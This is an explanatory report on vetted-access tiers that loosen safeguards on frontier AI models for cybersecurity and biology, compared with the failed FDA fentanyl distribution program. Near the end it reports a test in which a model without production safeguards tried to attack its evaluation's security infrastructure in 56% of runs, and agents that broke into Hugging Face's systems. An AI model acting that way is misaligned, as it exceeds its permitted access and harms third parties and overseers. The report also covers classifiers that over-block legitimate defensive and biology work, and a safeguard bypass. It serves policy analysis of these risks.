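# Designing vetted-access tiers for frontier AI models with fewer safeguards

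## Why developers give some customers weaker safeguards

A vetted-access tier gives only approved applicants access to an AI model with some of its usual safeguards reduced. As of late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both run such tiers, mainly for cybersecurity and biology. The strongest models can do much of a professional's work in these fields, and they could do the same work for a criminal or a hostile state.

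Ordinary users get the default safeguards of refusals, automatic blocks and monitoring. Approved customers get fewer refusals and blocks, but they must still follow the developer's usage policy, and some requests are off limits to everyone. In mid-2026, for instance, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* listed ransomware code and mass data theft as uses that would stay blocked even for approved customers.

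### The layers of protection

Developers protect a model in layers and can loosen each one separately. The innermost layer is training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of requests to steal login credentials. These refusals are part of the model itself, so removing them generally requires training another version.

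Classifiers are automatic systems, separate from the model, that read requests and answers and block, reroute or flag the risky ones. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers sent requests about hacking, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user got a notice. A developer can make a classifier less strict for one customer without changing it for the others, and this requires no retraining.

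The outermost layer is the account, where limits determine which models a customer can call and how long the developer keeps the customer's prompts and answers. Anthropic keeps them for 30 days on its strongest models, with exceptions for some organizations, because certain attacks can't be detected from any single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. An approved account can reach models that are closed to others, but it usually has to accept conditions, including data retention, that an ordinary business customer can often decline.

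An OpenAI test from August 2026 shows that automatic screening and trained refusals are separate layers. The company gave its models requests for advanced attack techniques, such as chaining several flaws into one exploit or bypassing a login. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them under default safeguards. The same model completed 2.0% at a vetted tier called Daybreak Blue, which removes the automatic screening of cybersecurity requests but leaves the trained refusals in place. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI had retrained to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

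The 2.0% figure probably understates the usefulness of Daybreak Blue. OpenAI tested it on the most dangerous security tasks, which the model declines even without the screening. Removing the screening should help most with routine defensive work like analyzing malware, but OpenAI gave no figure for that work.

### Dual-use work

The case for loosening anything rests on dual-use work: work, such as testing an exploit, that defenders need and attackers could also use.

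For example, a security team may learn of a flaw in software its company runs. Patching takes time and can break things, so the team first wants to confirm that an attacker could exploit the flaw on the company's servers. After patching, it wants to confirm that the same attack fails. Both checks require a working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a request of this kind, for a critical vulnerability in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. Under default safeguards, either the system flags the chat as a possible cybersecurity risk, or the model declines to write the exploit and offers substitutes, including a scanner that looks up the installed version. From the version number, the team can learn that it may have a problem, but not whether anyone can get in.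 For an approved defender, the same model wrote a deliberately vulnerable test server, the exploit and instructions for running them, but refused to test the exploit on a live target. The more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program for attacking live targets and used it locally to break into the vulnerable test service. OpenAI picked these examples to advertise the program, so they illustrate the difference between levels but don't measure it.

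An attacker trying to break into unpatched servers needs the same file and can ask for it in the same words. OpenAI had made this point in February about a simpler request, "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could lead to either a fix or a break-in. A better classifier helps only to the extent that the text of a request shows how the answer will be used.

Classifiers also block many requests that are not dual-use. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets them to trigger on requests it knows are probably harmless. With this "safety margin", fewer harmful requests slip through, and a jailbreak (a prompt that tricks the safeguards) will often unlock only something harmless. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but most sessions presumably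 had nothing to do with security or biology. A penetration tester, whose job is to attack a client's systems with permission, would trigger them far more often.

The margin may withhold little from attackers. In June 2026 Anthropic learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then found that weaker models, including some from competitors, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit in the report. The company had an obvious interest in showing that the bypass was minor. If Anthropic was right, though, the block had hindered defenders while doing very little to stop attackers. Anthropic still tightened the classifier, accepting that it would flag more harmless requests during routine coding.

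Legitimate biology research can also involve dangerous pathogens and toxins. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril was developed from research on snake venom components that sharply lower blood pressure. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses both cases to explain why the company at first blocked almost all biology questions. In August, the company rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology-related reroutings by about 85% in its own tests. This mostly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research.

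Evidence from outside the companies is thinner, but it supports the same conclusion. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, reports interviews suggesting that safeguards often restrict benevolent uses of AI agents in computational biology. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledges "high friction" for some researchers.

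Anthropic made a similar correction in cybersecurity with Fable 5.1, in September. It expected users of its coding tool to see about 60% fewer interventions per session, partly because it now let the model look for vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the classifiers still redirected penetration testing and exploit writing. Better classifiers therefore mainly help people whose work only looks risky. When the work is dual-use, the developer needs to know something about the person asking, which it can learn through vetting. However, Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers already disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, and such attackers can also mislead the developer when they apply for access.

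### Early access and reduced safeguards

Vetted access differs from early access, although people often confuse the two in public debate. Early access gives some customers a model before others, and this head start ends once the model is on general sale or rivals have released something as strong. Reduced safeguards mean that a model will do things for some customers that it refuses to do for the rest. This arrangement has no natural end date, because testers will still need exploits that the model refuses to write for other customers.

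Project Glasswing began as an early-access program in April 2026, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, to a selected group of organizations but did not release it to the public. In *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic wrote of giving defenders "a head start". The programmer Simon Willison backed the decision in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), agreeing that the software industry needed time to prepare.

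A week later OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive version of its existing GPT-5.4. Willison (2026) read it as OpenAI's answer to Mythos and found the announcement hard to follow. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* compared Anthropic's rollout to about 40 organizations with OpenAI's to thousands of individuals. By June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* was calling both strategies "selective access". Both companies were choosing who could use dangerous capabilities, but Anthropic was delaying wider access to a model, while OpenAI was loosening an existing model's restrictions for verified users.

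The companies' own terms can be confusing. OpenAI, for example, uses "trusted access" for two different arrangements. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that in April OpenAI released a new life sciences model to selected enterprise customers through what it called a "trusted access program". OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* uses the same phrase for a tier that lets vetted organizations use the company's mainline models for biology.

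Early access and weaker safeguards call for different evidence. Early access works if defenders use the time well. By June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said the bottleneck had moved to verifying and patching them. That suggests the head start was worth something, but it isn't evidence about whether vetting keeps out people who would misuse a permissive model.

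A more permissive model is not necessarily more capable. OpenAI said that it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests and did not expect it to outperform GPT-5.5 on every security test. GPT-5.6-Cyber received extra training in attack skills and was better than the general model at turning known flaws into exploits, but it scored lower on a test of finding vulnerabilities and writing them up. OpenAI attributed the lower score to the model's shorter, less detailed reports.

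### The programs of 2026

The cybersecurity safeguards OpenAI began adding in 2025 got in the way of legitimate security work. On February 5, 2026, when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the company began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber to reduce this friction for vetted users. Security researchers who needed even more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only program. The April 14 expansion of the pilot, described in OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), added more tiers, with GPT-5.4-Cyber at the top. Among other things, that model could analyze compiled software for malware or flaws without the source code.

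Anthropic instead used Project Glasswing to give selected organizations access to a model that it was not willing to sell to the public. The launch partners in April included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and organizations that maintain other critical software brought the total to about 50. On June 2 Anthropic announced roughly 150 more, for a total of about 200 according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic wrote the same day in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards good enough for a general release.

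On June 9, Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale and gave Glasswing's partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cybersecurity safeguards. Until then, the partners had access to a model that the public lacked. Now their advantage was having fewer safeguards on the same model. US export controls took both versions offline for almost three weeks in June, but Anthropic kept the arrangement and repeated it in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

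OpenAI made its program part of Daybreak, a wider cybersecurity initiative. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* described three model tiers at launch, the lowest being GPT-5.5 for general use. In August the company divided vetted access into Daybreak Blue, for defensive work with general-purpose models, and Daybreak Red, for authorized attack work with specialized models.

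Until October 6, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gave approved customers a single level of reduced safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models but left out the stronger Mythos class. Anthropic then replaced that level with three tiers, according to its *Cyber Verification Program*: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. All three include Mythos models. A parallel Life Sciences Verification Program had enrolled its first participants by September.

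Anthropic also tried to avoid the problem by not letting customers prompt the model directly. Since August, its Claude Security product has used Mythos to scan a customer's own code and return findings and suggested patches. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access poses the worst risk. The product suits a team that wants its code fixed, but it is of little use to a penetration tester, who needs the exploit itself.

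### The decisions a designer faces

The designer of such a program first has to decide what each tier unlocks, because the strictness of every later check depends on it. The designer then sets the criteria for admission and decides whether the company applies them alone or together with a government or some outside body. Someone then has to verify each applicant's identity, workplace and stated purpose. The designer must also decide whether the money applicants spend as customers should count in their favor.

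Even after approval, access can leak from an approved user to someone nobody vetted, so the program needs ways to contain leaks and monitor how customers use their access, along with rules for suspending, removing and readmitting them. Vetting also delays or wrongly rejects some defenders and scientists, and the designer has to measure that harm to know when to drop the vetting requirement. AI developers have published little about how their choices on these matters have turned out. Medicine has a longer record, as US regulators have for decades allowed certain risky drugs onto the market only under special controls on who may prescribe, dispense or receive them.

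## How restricted drug distribution works, and how the fentanyl program failed

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require a safety program, called a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), for a drug whose risks are too serious to manage with a warning label. Congress gave it this power in 2007, after many users of the painkiller Vioxx died of heart attacks and strokes. A REMS allows the sale of a drug that would otherwise be too dangerous to approve. According to *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs* (2023), 63 drugs or drug classes had a REMS in May 2023. All but four included controls on use, such as blood tests, patient registries or certification for doctors and pharmacies.

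### How a REMS works

The FDA decides that a drug needs a REMS and sets the requirements. The manufacturer then designs the program, submits it for approval and runs it. Companies that sell similar drugs can share one program and hire contractors for the daily work.

The program for fast-acting fentanyl, which opened in 2012, had controls at each step between the factory and the patient. Doctors had to complete training and enroll before prescribing the drug, and pharmacies had to do the same before dispensing it. Wholesalers agreed to supply only enrolled pharmacies, and patients signed a form saying they understood the risks. The pharmacist sent the details of each prescription to a central system, which authorized or rejected it.

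The manufacturers reported to the FDA after six months, after a year and then annually. The FDA aims to review such reports within six months and can then require changes to the program.

Under this arrangement, the company that profits from each sale is also responsible for limiting sales and measuring how well the limits work. The HHS Office of Inspector General, the US health department's internal watchdog, had already found in a 2013 review that fewer than 15% of the programs it examined had met their goals and that half of the manufacturers' reports were incomplete (cited in its *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies*, 2020).

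### The rules for fast-acting fentanyl

Transmucosal immediate-release fentanyl (TIRF) drugs are lozenges, tablets, films and sprays that deliver fentanyl through the lining of the mouth or nose. Fentanyl is 50 to 100 times as powerful as morphine. The FDA approved TIRF drugs only for cancer patients who already take opioids around the clock and still have sudden bursts of pain. These patients' bodies have adapted to opioids, but in a patient without that tolerance, a TIRF drug can cause fatal breathing failure. The FDA considers patients tolerant if they have taken 60 milligrams of oral morphine a day, or an equivalent dose of another opioid, for at least a week.

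The makers of these drugs formed the TIRF REMS Industry Group to run a single program for all of them. *Review of the sixth Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) Assessment Report* (Cerny and Harris, 2017), an internal FDA review, describes the program's rules. Doctors and pharmacies had to re-enroll every two years. The system enrolled patients automatically when a pharmacy processed their first prescription. The doctor then had ten working days to send in an agreement signed with the patient, and the pharmacy could fill up to three prescriptions in the meantime. By October 2016 the program had 8,151 enrolled prescribers and 42,665 enrolled pharmacies, and it had enrolled 42,164 patients in total.

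The system could confirm that a doctor had enrolled, but it relied on the doctor's word that the patient was opioid tolerant, and the FDA soon weakened what the doctor had to attest. Rollman, Heyward and colleagues, in *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* (2019), traced the change through FDA documents. The agreement form originally included the statement "My patient is opioid tolerant". After the manufacturers and some doctors complained that this requirement restricted clinical judgment, the FDA replaced the statement with one in which the doctor claimed to understand what opioid tolerance means, so a doctor could sign truthfully and still give the drug to a patient who had never taken an opioid.

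### What the evaluations found

Rollman and colleagues obtained 4,877 pages on the program's first five years through a public-records request and an appeal against the FDA's redactions. The documents included the manufacturers' reports, which relied heavily on surveys. In each round, the consortium surveyed about 300 prescribers, 300 pharmacists and up to 310 patients. It had agreed with the FDA that a 65% rate of correct answers would show adequate understanding. Prescribers scored well above this. After one year, 87.4% knew that patients without tolerance must not take TIRF drugs, and after five years 91.8% did.

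Prescription records, however, suggested that many patients who got TIRF drugs were not opioid-tolerant. In 2015, at the FDA's request, the consortium checked whether patients had filled a sufficient opioid prescription covering the week before they got a TIRF drug. Of 25,322 patients, 12,916 (51%) had not. The FDA used a lower figure, about 42%, from the same year's assessment. A year later, the manufacturers repeated the analysis for each product and found that between 34.6% and 55.4% of patients lacked tolerance.

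Cerny and Harris concluded in December 2017 that the program was "not meeting its overall goal or most of the objectives". According to their review, FDA epidemiologists felt strongly that prescription records can't establish tolerance, because the records leave out opioids that patients receive in hospitals and clinics and don't show how much a patient takes. The consortium's result also depended on which patients it counted. About 63% of patients had filled an opioid prescription 8 to 30 days before their first TIRF drug. The share rose to about 75% when the consortium excluded people with no earlier prescriptions of any kind in the database, some of whom had probably filled them elsewhere.

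The true share of patients at risk may therefore have been lower than the headline figures. It could also have been higher, since filling a prescription doesn't prove that the dose was large enough to create tolerance. *Assessment of Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing of Opioid Analgesics Requiring Prior Opioid Tolerance* (2020) used electronic health records as well as insurance claims, which should reduce missing data. It covered 153,385 courses of treatment with any opioid labeled only for tolerant patients, a wider group than TIRF drugs. More than half of the patients showed no evidence of tolerance.

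These figures have no baseline, so they can't show whether the program changed anything. Fleischman, Auth and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program*, examined this using 2010 to 2014 claims from Medicare, which insures older and disabled Americans. The claims covered 99,601 TIRF prescriptions for 10,472 patients. The researchers projected the prescribing trend from before the program opened in March 2012 and measured how far later prescribing departed from it.

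Prescribing was falling by 1% a month before the program began. It dropped by 26.7% when the program started, then rose by an average of 2% a month, and from mid-2013 it was back near its old level. Fewer doctors were prescribing the drugs by then, so those who remained were writing more prescriptions each.

The program does seem to have done some good. Before it began, about 30% of first TIRF prescriptions went to patients without known tolerance. That share fell by more than a fifth at launch and kept falling by about 2% a month, even as total prescribing recovered. Other efforts against opioid abuse were also under way, so the program may not have caused all of the decline. Fleischman and colleagues counted patients as tolerant if their opioid prescriptions had been large enough over any of several periods, the longest being 90 days. This test was looser than the manufacturers', which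 may explain part of the gap between the two sets of figures.

Under the program, prescriptions initially fell by 26.9% for patients with a cancer diagnosis that year and 27.0% for those without one, so the people for whom the FDA had approved the drug lost access at about the same rate as everyone else. Over the whole period, 72% of prescriptions went to patients without cancer. Using a broader definition of cancer, the researchers found a small, temporary increase in the share going to patients with cancer.

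The harm that followed is harder to estimate. The manufacturers' data for the fourth year included 291 deaths associated with TIRF drugs, and the HHS Office of Inspector General reported that up to 57% of them may have involved uses the FDA had not approved. Cerny and Harris found that rates of most harmful events had risen for TIRF drugs but had mostly fallen, or risen much less, for comparable opioids. However, the TIRF numbers were small and erratic.

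### Why the program did not correct itself

#### Testing knowledge instead of conduct

The surveys mostly measured whether people knew the rules, but one question was about what doctors did. In the fourth year, 34.2% of prescribers reported giving TIRF drugs to patients with chronic pain that did not come from cancer, an unapproved use. The following year's question was about which uses the FDA had approved, and 18.4% got it wrong. Because the two questions measured different things, the lower figure does not show that prescribing improved.

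The reasons that doctors in the fourth-year survey gave most often were that the drugs worked, that they worked fast or that other medicines had failed. More training is unlikely to change the mind of a doctor who knows the rule and disagrees with it. Spain had a similar experience with the same drugs. *Appropriateness of Prescribing Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl in the Emergency Room* reports that health authorities in the Valencia region tried a warning letter and two reviews of patients' medication, which reduced inappropriate prescribing only modestly and for a short time.

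The surveys were weak even as a test of knowledge. The consortium paid prescribers $125 to take part and closed each survey at about 300 responses, when only 5.8% of the prescribers it had contacted had answered. Cerny and Harris warned that these volunteers might not be typical.

#### Letting the seller define and report violations

The consortium also decided what counted as a violation. It recorded one against a doctor only after five patients' agreement forms were overdue. When the FDA objected, the consortium calculated that counting every missing form would raise the number of cases by about 323%. It offered a threshold of three forms, which would raise the number by 38%, and argued that this would protect patients' access to the drugs, but the FDA's reviewers wanted a threshold of one.

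Other violations became known mainly when the violator reported them. In the fifth year, the system rejected 10,225 prescriptions that it never later authorized. The FDA asked how many of these prescriptions pharmacies had dispensed anyway, and the consortium replied that it had "no way to systematically and accurately track" this. The consortium audited hospitals by faxing questionnaires to 12 of them. Five gave usable answers, and one of those admitted that its pharmacists had dispensed the drugs without any training on the program.

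The results were much worse when the Department of Defense compared its own dispensing records with the program's. Its pharmacies, which had to get authorization by phone or fax, had dispensed without authorization 59 of 99 times, and three of the 11 locations responsible had not even enrolled. All pharmacies of this type together handled under 1% of TIRF prescriptions, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary drugstores, for which no similar comparison existed.

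#### Collecting data that could not answer the question

The HHS Office of Inspector General reviewed the FDA's files from 2011 to 2017 and interviewed its staff. It found that the FDA had struggled for years to determine from the manufacturers' data whether the program was meeting its goals. One goal was to prevent overdoses caused by unsafe switches from one TIRF product to another. On this goal, the manufacturers sent survey results on whether doctors knew about the danger. They also sent reports of injuries and deaths as evidence on whether patients were opioid-tolerant, but those reports did not record tolerance.

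The FDA reviewed this material carefully and asked for improvements each year, but it did not request an analysis of prescription records until August 2015, more than three years after the program opened. The manufacturers pooled their data, so the FDA couldn't tell whether one product was causing most of the problems. Rollman and colleagues found that the FDA generally took eight to ten months to reply, which left the manufacturers little time to change anything before their next report.

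A related program for long-acting opioids ran into the same difficulty. Prescribing and harm both declined, but both had been declining before the program started, so the FDA could not attribute the declines to the program. In 2018 the agency changed the program's goal from reducing harm to educating doctors and other health workers, which was easier to measure. The training was voluntary, and the manufacturers had never trained even half of their target number of doctors.

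#### Leaving the sanctions unused

The TIRF program had a written plan for dealing with violations, with responses ranging from warnings to removal. The plan counted prescribing to a patient without opioid tolerance as a violation. Yet in five years the consortium reported no cases of this and removed no doctors for it, although its own prescription data suggested there were thousands of cases.

The consortium did sometimes act over paperwork. One doctor twice failed to send in forms for six patients, then did not supply an acceptable improvement plan. The consortium suspended the doctor, received a plan a month later and restored access. Others received repeated warnings and had several plans rejected but never lost access. The FDA's reviewers eventually proposed a warning for the first violation, suspension for the second and a three-year ban for the third.

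The FDA could fine a manufacturer or declare its drug misbranded, but the HHS Office of Inspector General considered these measures impractical for simple violations and warned that they could cut off patients who needed the drug. As of September 2019, the FDA had not found any manufacturer in violation of the program. The Office recommended that the FDA seek a quicker way to impose fines.

### The Insys scheme

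Subsys, a fentanyl spray that patients use under the tongue, joined the program in January 2012. Its maker, Insys Therapeutics, belonged to the consortium that ran the program and was also bribing doctors to prescribe the spray.

Insys paid prescribers for speaking events that were often a sham. The company admitted to illegal conduct in promoting Subsys, according to the Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Insys Therapeutics Agrees to Enter $225 Million Global Resolution*. The Department also alleged that Insys had given jobs to prescribers' relatives and friends and encouraged doctors to prescribe the spray to patients without cancer. According to WBFO's *UB graduate Kapoor sentenced for opioid-related scheme* (2020), Subsys could cost as much as $19,000 a month, and prosecutors argued that the company had lied to insurers to get them to pay.

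In May 2019 a federal jury convicted the company's founder, John Kapoor, and four other former executives of racketeering conspiracy. Kapoor was sentenced to 66 months in prison. Richard Simon, who had run national sales, received 33 months, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, in *Former National Sales Director of Insys Therapeutics Sentenced for Racketeering Conspiracy*. The office's *U.S. Attorney's Office Collects $48 Million Restitution Ordered Against Insys Executives* reports that prosecutors later collected more than $48 million in restitution for patients, insurers and Medicare.

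The scheme probably helped undo the program's early effect. Fleischman and colleagues noticed that the recovery in TIRF prescribing coincided with a surge in Subsys, which became the most commonly prescribed drug in the group. They also cite reports that Insys helped doctors and patients through the program's requirements. A doctor paid by Insys could take the training, pass the test and sign the forms like any other doctor. The program couldn't catch this because it included no check on why a doctor was prescribing the drug. The HHS Office of Inspector General recommended that the people reviewing these programs start consulting the FDA office that monitors drug advertising.

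### The redesign and the end of the drugs

In August 2018 the FDA took the evidence to a public meeting of outside advisers, and in March 2019 it announced a redesign. It approved the new rules in December 2020, and they took effect in March 2021. According to the FDA's *Questions and Answers*, doctors now had to document the patient's tolerance with every outpatient prescription. Pharmacists had to verify that tolerance before each dispensing, for example by checking the state's prescription database or the pharmacy's own records. Every outpatient also went into a registry, which the FDA could use to track overdoses and abuse. Doctors and pharmacies already in the program had to train and enroll again.

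This fixed the most obvious flaw, because a second person now had to check a fact about the patient before each sale. The FDA also narrowed the program's goals. The new goals covered tolerance but dropped the old phrase about prescribing "only to appropriate patients". The FDA said it had never meant the program to prevent prescribing for unapproved uses, which is generally legal. The HHS Office of Inspector General worried that doctors would take the change as permission to prescribe the drugs for other kinds of pain.

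There was little time to see whether the redesigned program worked, because the manufacturers stopped making all TIRF drugs on September 30, 2024, when fewer than 150 patients were still taking them. FDA's *Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl (TIRF) Medicines* emphasizes that the FDA did not request this. Pain News Network's *Cancer Patients Abandoned When Fentanyl Painkillers Discontinued* reports that over 4,700 patients had been in the program in 2017. A patient interviewed for the article blamed the stricter rules, saying they created so much work that doctors avoided the drugs. The article also mentions the price, often thousands of dollars for a supply that insurance did not cover.

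The new rules may well have driven some patients away, but they can't explain the whole decline. New enrollments fell by half in the year to October 2016, from 8,740 to 4,225, long before the redesign. The Insys prosecutions and growing alarm about opioids probably contributed. A count of patients also doesn't show how many of those who stopped had needed the drug.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

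Vetted access to AI has the same conflict of interest. OpenAI and Anthropic decide who gets access, sell the service and keep the records of what happens afterward. The fentanyl manufacturers' records mattered because the FDA could demand them, and Rollman and colleagues could then request them from the FDA. Public-records requests do not cover an AI company's private files, so outsiders depend more on what the company chooses to publish.

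Both kinds of program also approve a person rather than each use. A certified doctor could prescribe fentanyl to the wrong patient, and an approved penetration tester can write an exploit for a system that the client does not own. The fentanyl surveys are a reason not to treat training certificates and signed promises as evidence that approved people will use their access properly. The prescribing figures suggest that restrictions can also keep out people with a legitimate need, since the fentanyl program initially turned away cancer patients at the same rate as everyone else.

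Applicants for AI access, however, differ from the doctors who prescribed fentanyl. A doctor has a license to lose and an identification number that the program could match to each prescription. A penetration tester or computational biologist usually has neither, so an AI developer has to establish much of what a medical board would already have checked. Most doctors who broke the TIRF rules weren't trying to hurt anyone; some thought the drug would help, and others wanted the money. An AI developer also has to guard against applicants who lie from the start because they intend to attack a third party. The share of fentanyl patients without opioid tolerance therefore can't be used to estimate how many approved AI customers would misuse their access. Surveys and averages are also much better at revealing a common mistake than at revealing a handful of malicious accounts.

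Doses are easier to control than information. A pharmacy can count its fentanyl lozenges, and each one can be used only once. But anyone who gets a working exploit from a model can copy it indefinitely, and the developer can't recall it by closing their account.

In other respects, AI developers have the advantage. The FDA waited years for rough, indirect evidence of what doctors were doing. A developer that stores prompts and answers can read what a customer asked for and what the model produced, though the text may not show whether the customer had permission to attack a particular system. A developer that retains no data loses most of this advantage. Developers can also respond to a violation by returning one customer to the default safeguards while everyone else keeps their access.

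## Choosing what each tier unlocks

The FDA approved fast-acting fentanyl for one kind of pain, so one set of rules could cover it. A general-purpose model can explain a firewall setting, write an exploit or help sabotage a power station. A customer with a legitimate reason to ask for an exploit may have no legitimate reason to ask about sabotaging a power station, so a designer has to sort activities before deciding what to require of applicants.

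### Sorting the activities

Some activities can be open to every user, some only to approved users, and some to nobody. After Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale, it published a detailed attempt to sort activities in this way. It used four categories, which its classifiers try to tell apart.

Benign use includes managing patches, analyzing logs and fixing known vulnerabilities. Low-risk dual use includes scanning internet-facing systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic wants both to be broadly available, although its safety margin still blocks a large fraction of low-risk dual-use requests.

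High-risk dual use, the category a vetted tier is meant to unlock, covers penetration testing, exploit writing and moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network. Security professionals do this work every day under contract, but doing it without the owner's permission is a crime. Anthropic blocked the whole category on Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit access to people it could trust.

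Anthropic prohibits activities that help attackers far more than defenders, such as ransomware, sabotage of physical machinery and attacks on the internet's routing system. Some prohibited activities have legitimate uses. Defenders regularly practice evading antivirus software, for instance, but Anthropic blocks this because it can do so much harm and is common in real attacks. The ban reflects a balance of benefit and harm, which can shift once a developer knows its customers better. By October, Anthropic's Red Team tier allowed "adversary emulation" and "offensive tool development", which would be hard without some of the techniques on the earlier prohibited list.

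The boundaries are also unclear in practice. Anthropic counted reverse-engineering malware as benign, yet in October it warned ordinary users that its classifiers might interrupt malware analysis. Much of the value of a basic defensive tier probably comes from blocking less of the work that the developer never meant to forbid.

Applicants may describe risky work as something milder. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes rating an AI system on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in and its declared use, then assigning it the highest tier that any of these indicates. A declared purpose could therefore raise the tier but never lower it. The same rule would suit single activities, so someone who wants a working exploit for a classroom demonstration should face the same checks as anyone else who wants one.

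### The break-even rule

Whether a tier is worth opening depends on how many of its approved customers will misuse it. Let p be that share, B the average benefit that reduced safeguards bring to each honest customer, and H the average harm that each misuser adds. For each approved customer, the expected benefit is (1 − p) × B and the expected harm is p × H. The benefit is larger as long as

p < B / (B + H)

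With invented figures of $1,000 for B and $100,000 for H, the tier breaks even at 1,000 / 101,000, or about 1 misuser in 100 customers. If H is $10 million, it breaks even at only about 1 in 10,000. A program with 5,000 approved customers would then produce about $5 million in benefits, and a single misuser would cause twice that amount in harm.

Here, p is the share of misusers among the people the developer approves, not among everyone who applies. If the checks can't bring p below the limit, the developer has to strengthen them or remove the most dangerous activities from the tier.

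The rule also helps decide how finely to divide the tiers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a tier has 1,000 approved defenders and that exploit writing is worth $10,000 to 100 of them and nothing to the rest. B averages $1,000 across the tier, so with H at $10 million the rule allows 1 misuser in 10,000. If only those 100 get access to exploit writing, B rises to $10,000 and the allowable share of misusers rises to about 1 in 1,000. Anthropic follows similar reasoning at its top tier, where applicants have to explain what they can't do with the tier below. Running critical infrastructure isn't enough to qualify, because most operators mainly need defensive help.

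One weakness of the rule is that it treats honest customers as harmless, when an AI agent can cause damage that its user never wanted. OpenAI warns that reduced safeguards increase this risk too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test that the company designed after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI gave models very hard exploit-writing tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while the newer model Astra never did. A designer should subtract the expected harm of such accidents from B. If that harm exceeds the benefit of the reduced safeguards, no amount of vetting can justify the tier.

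Averages are also a poor guide to rare disasters, because one misuser might cause nearly all of a program's harm. A developer may reasonably require a lower share than the formula gives when that harm would be irreversible.

### Putting numbers on harm and benefit

H counts only the harm beyond what an attacker could already do with freely available models and other tools. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw that month would have been serious if nothing else could find it. Today the same jailbreak would add no harm, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

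The comparison should be with tools that attackers can actually use. When Anthropic investigated the Amazon researchers' bypass of Fable 5, weaker models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A model that anyone can download sets a firmer baseline than one on a competitor's servers, because the competitor can tighten its safeguards or close an attacker's account.

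H also changes over time. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites an estimate that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones. If that is right and the Chinese models have weaker safeguards, restricting a skill may make a large difference for only about seven months. A designer would have to re-estimate H whenever a strong open model appears and for each new model the developer builds.

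Nobody can estimate H precisely. Anthropic put the worldwide cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year and called even that figure hard to estimate. A reliable total still wouldn't show how much damage one dishonest customer adds, which could range from an exploit that never works outside the lab to a hospital shutdown. Raising H from $100,000 to $10 million cuts the tolerable share a hundredfold, so the formula is more useful for comparing tiers and exposing assumptions than for calculating an exact limit.

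The benefit is also uncertain, though it could be well above $1,000. The security company Palo Alto Networks claims, according to the research group Epoch AI, that frontier models did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. But that claim is about the models' total benefit, and B should include only what customers gain from the reduced safeguards.

B should also include benefits to outsiders. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. An attacker could have combined them to escape one of the browser's protective layers. OpenAI reported the flaws to Google, whose fix also protects people outside Daybreak. If B were $100,000, a tier with H at $10 million could tolerate about 1 misuser in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000.

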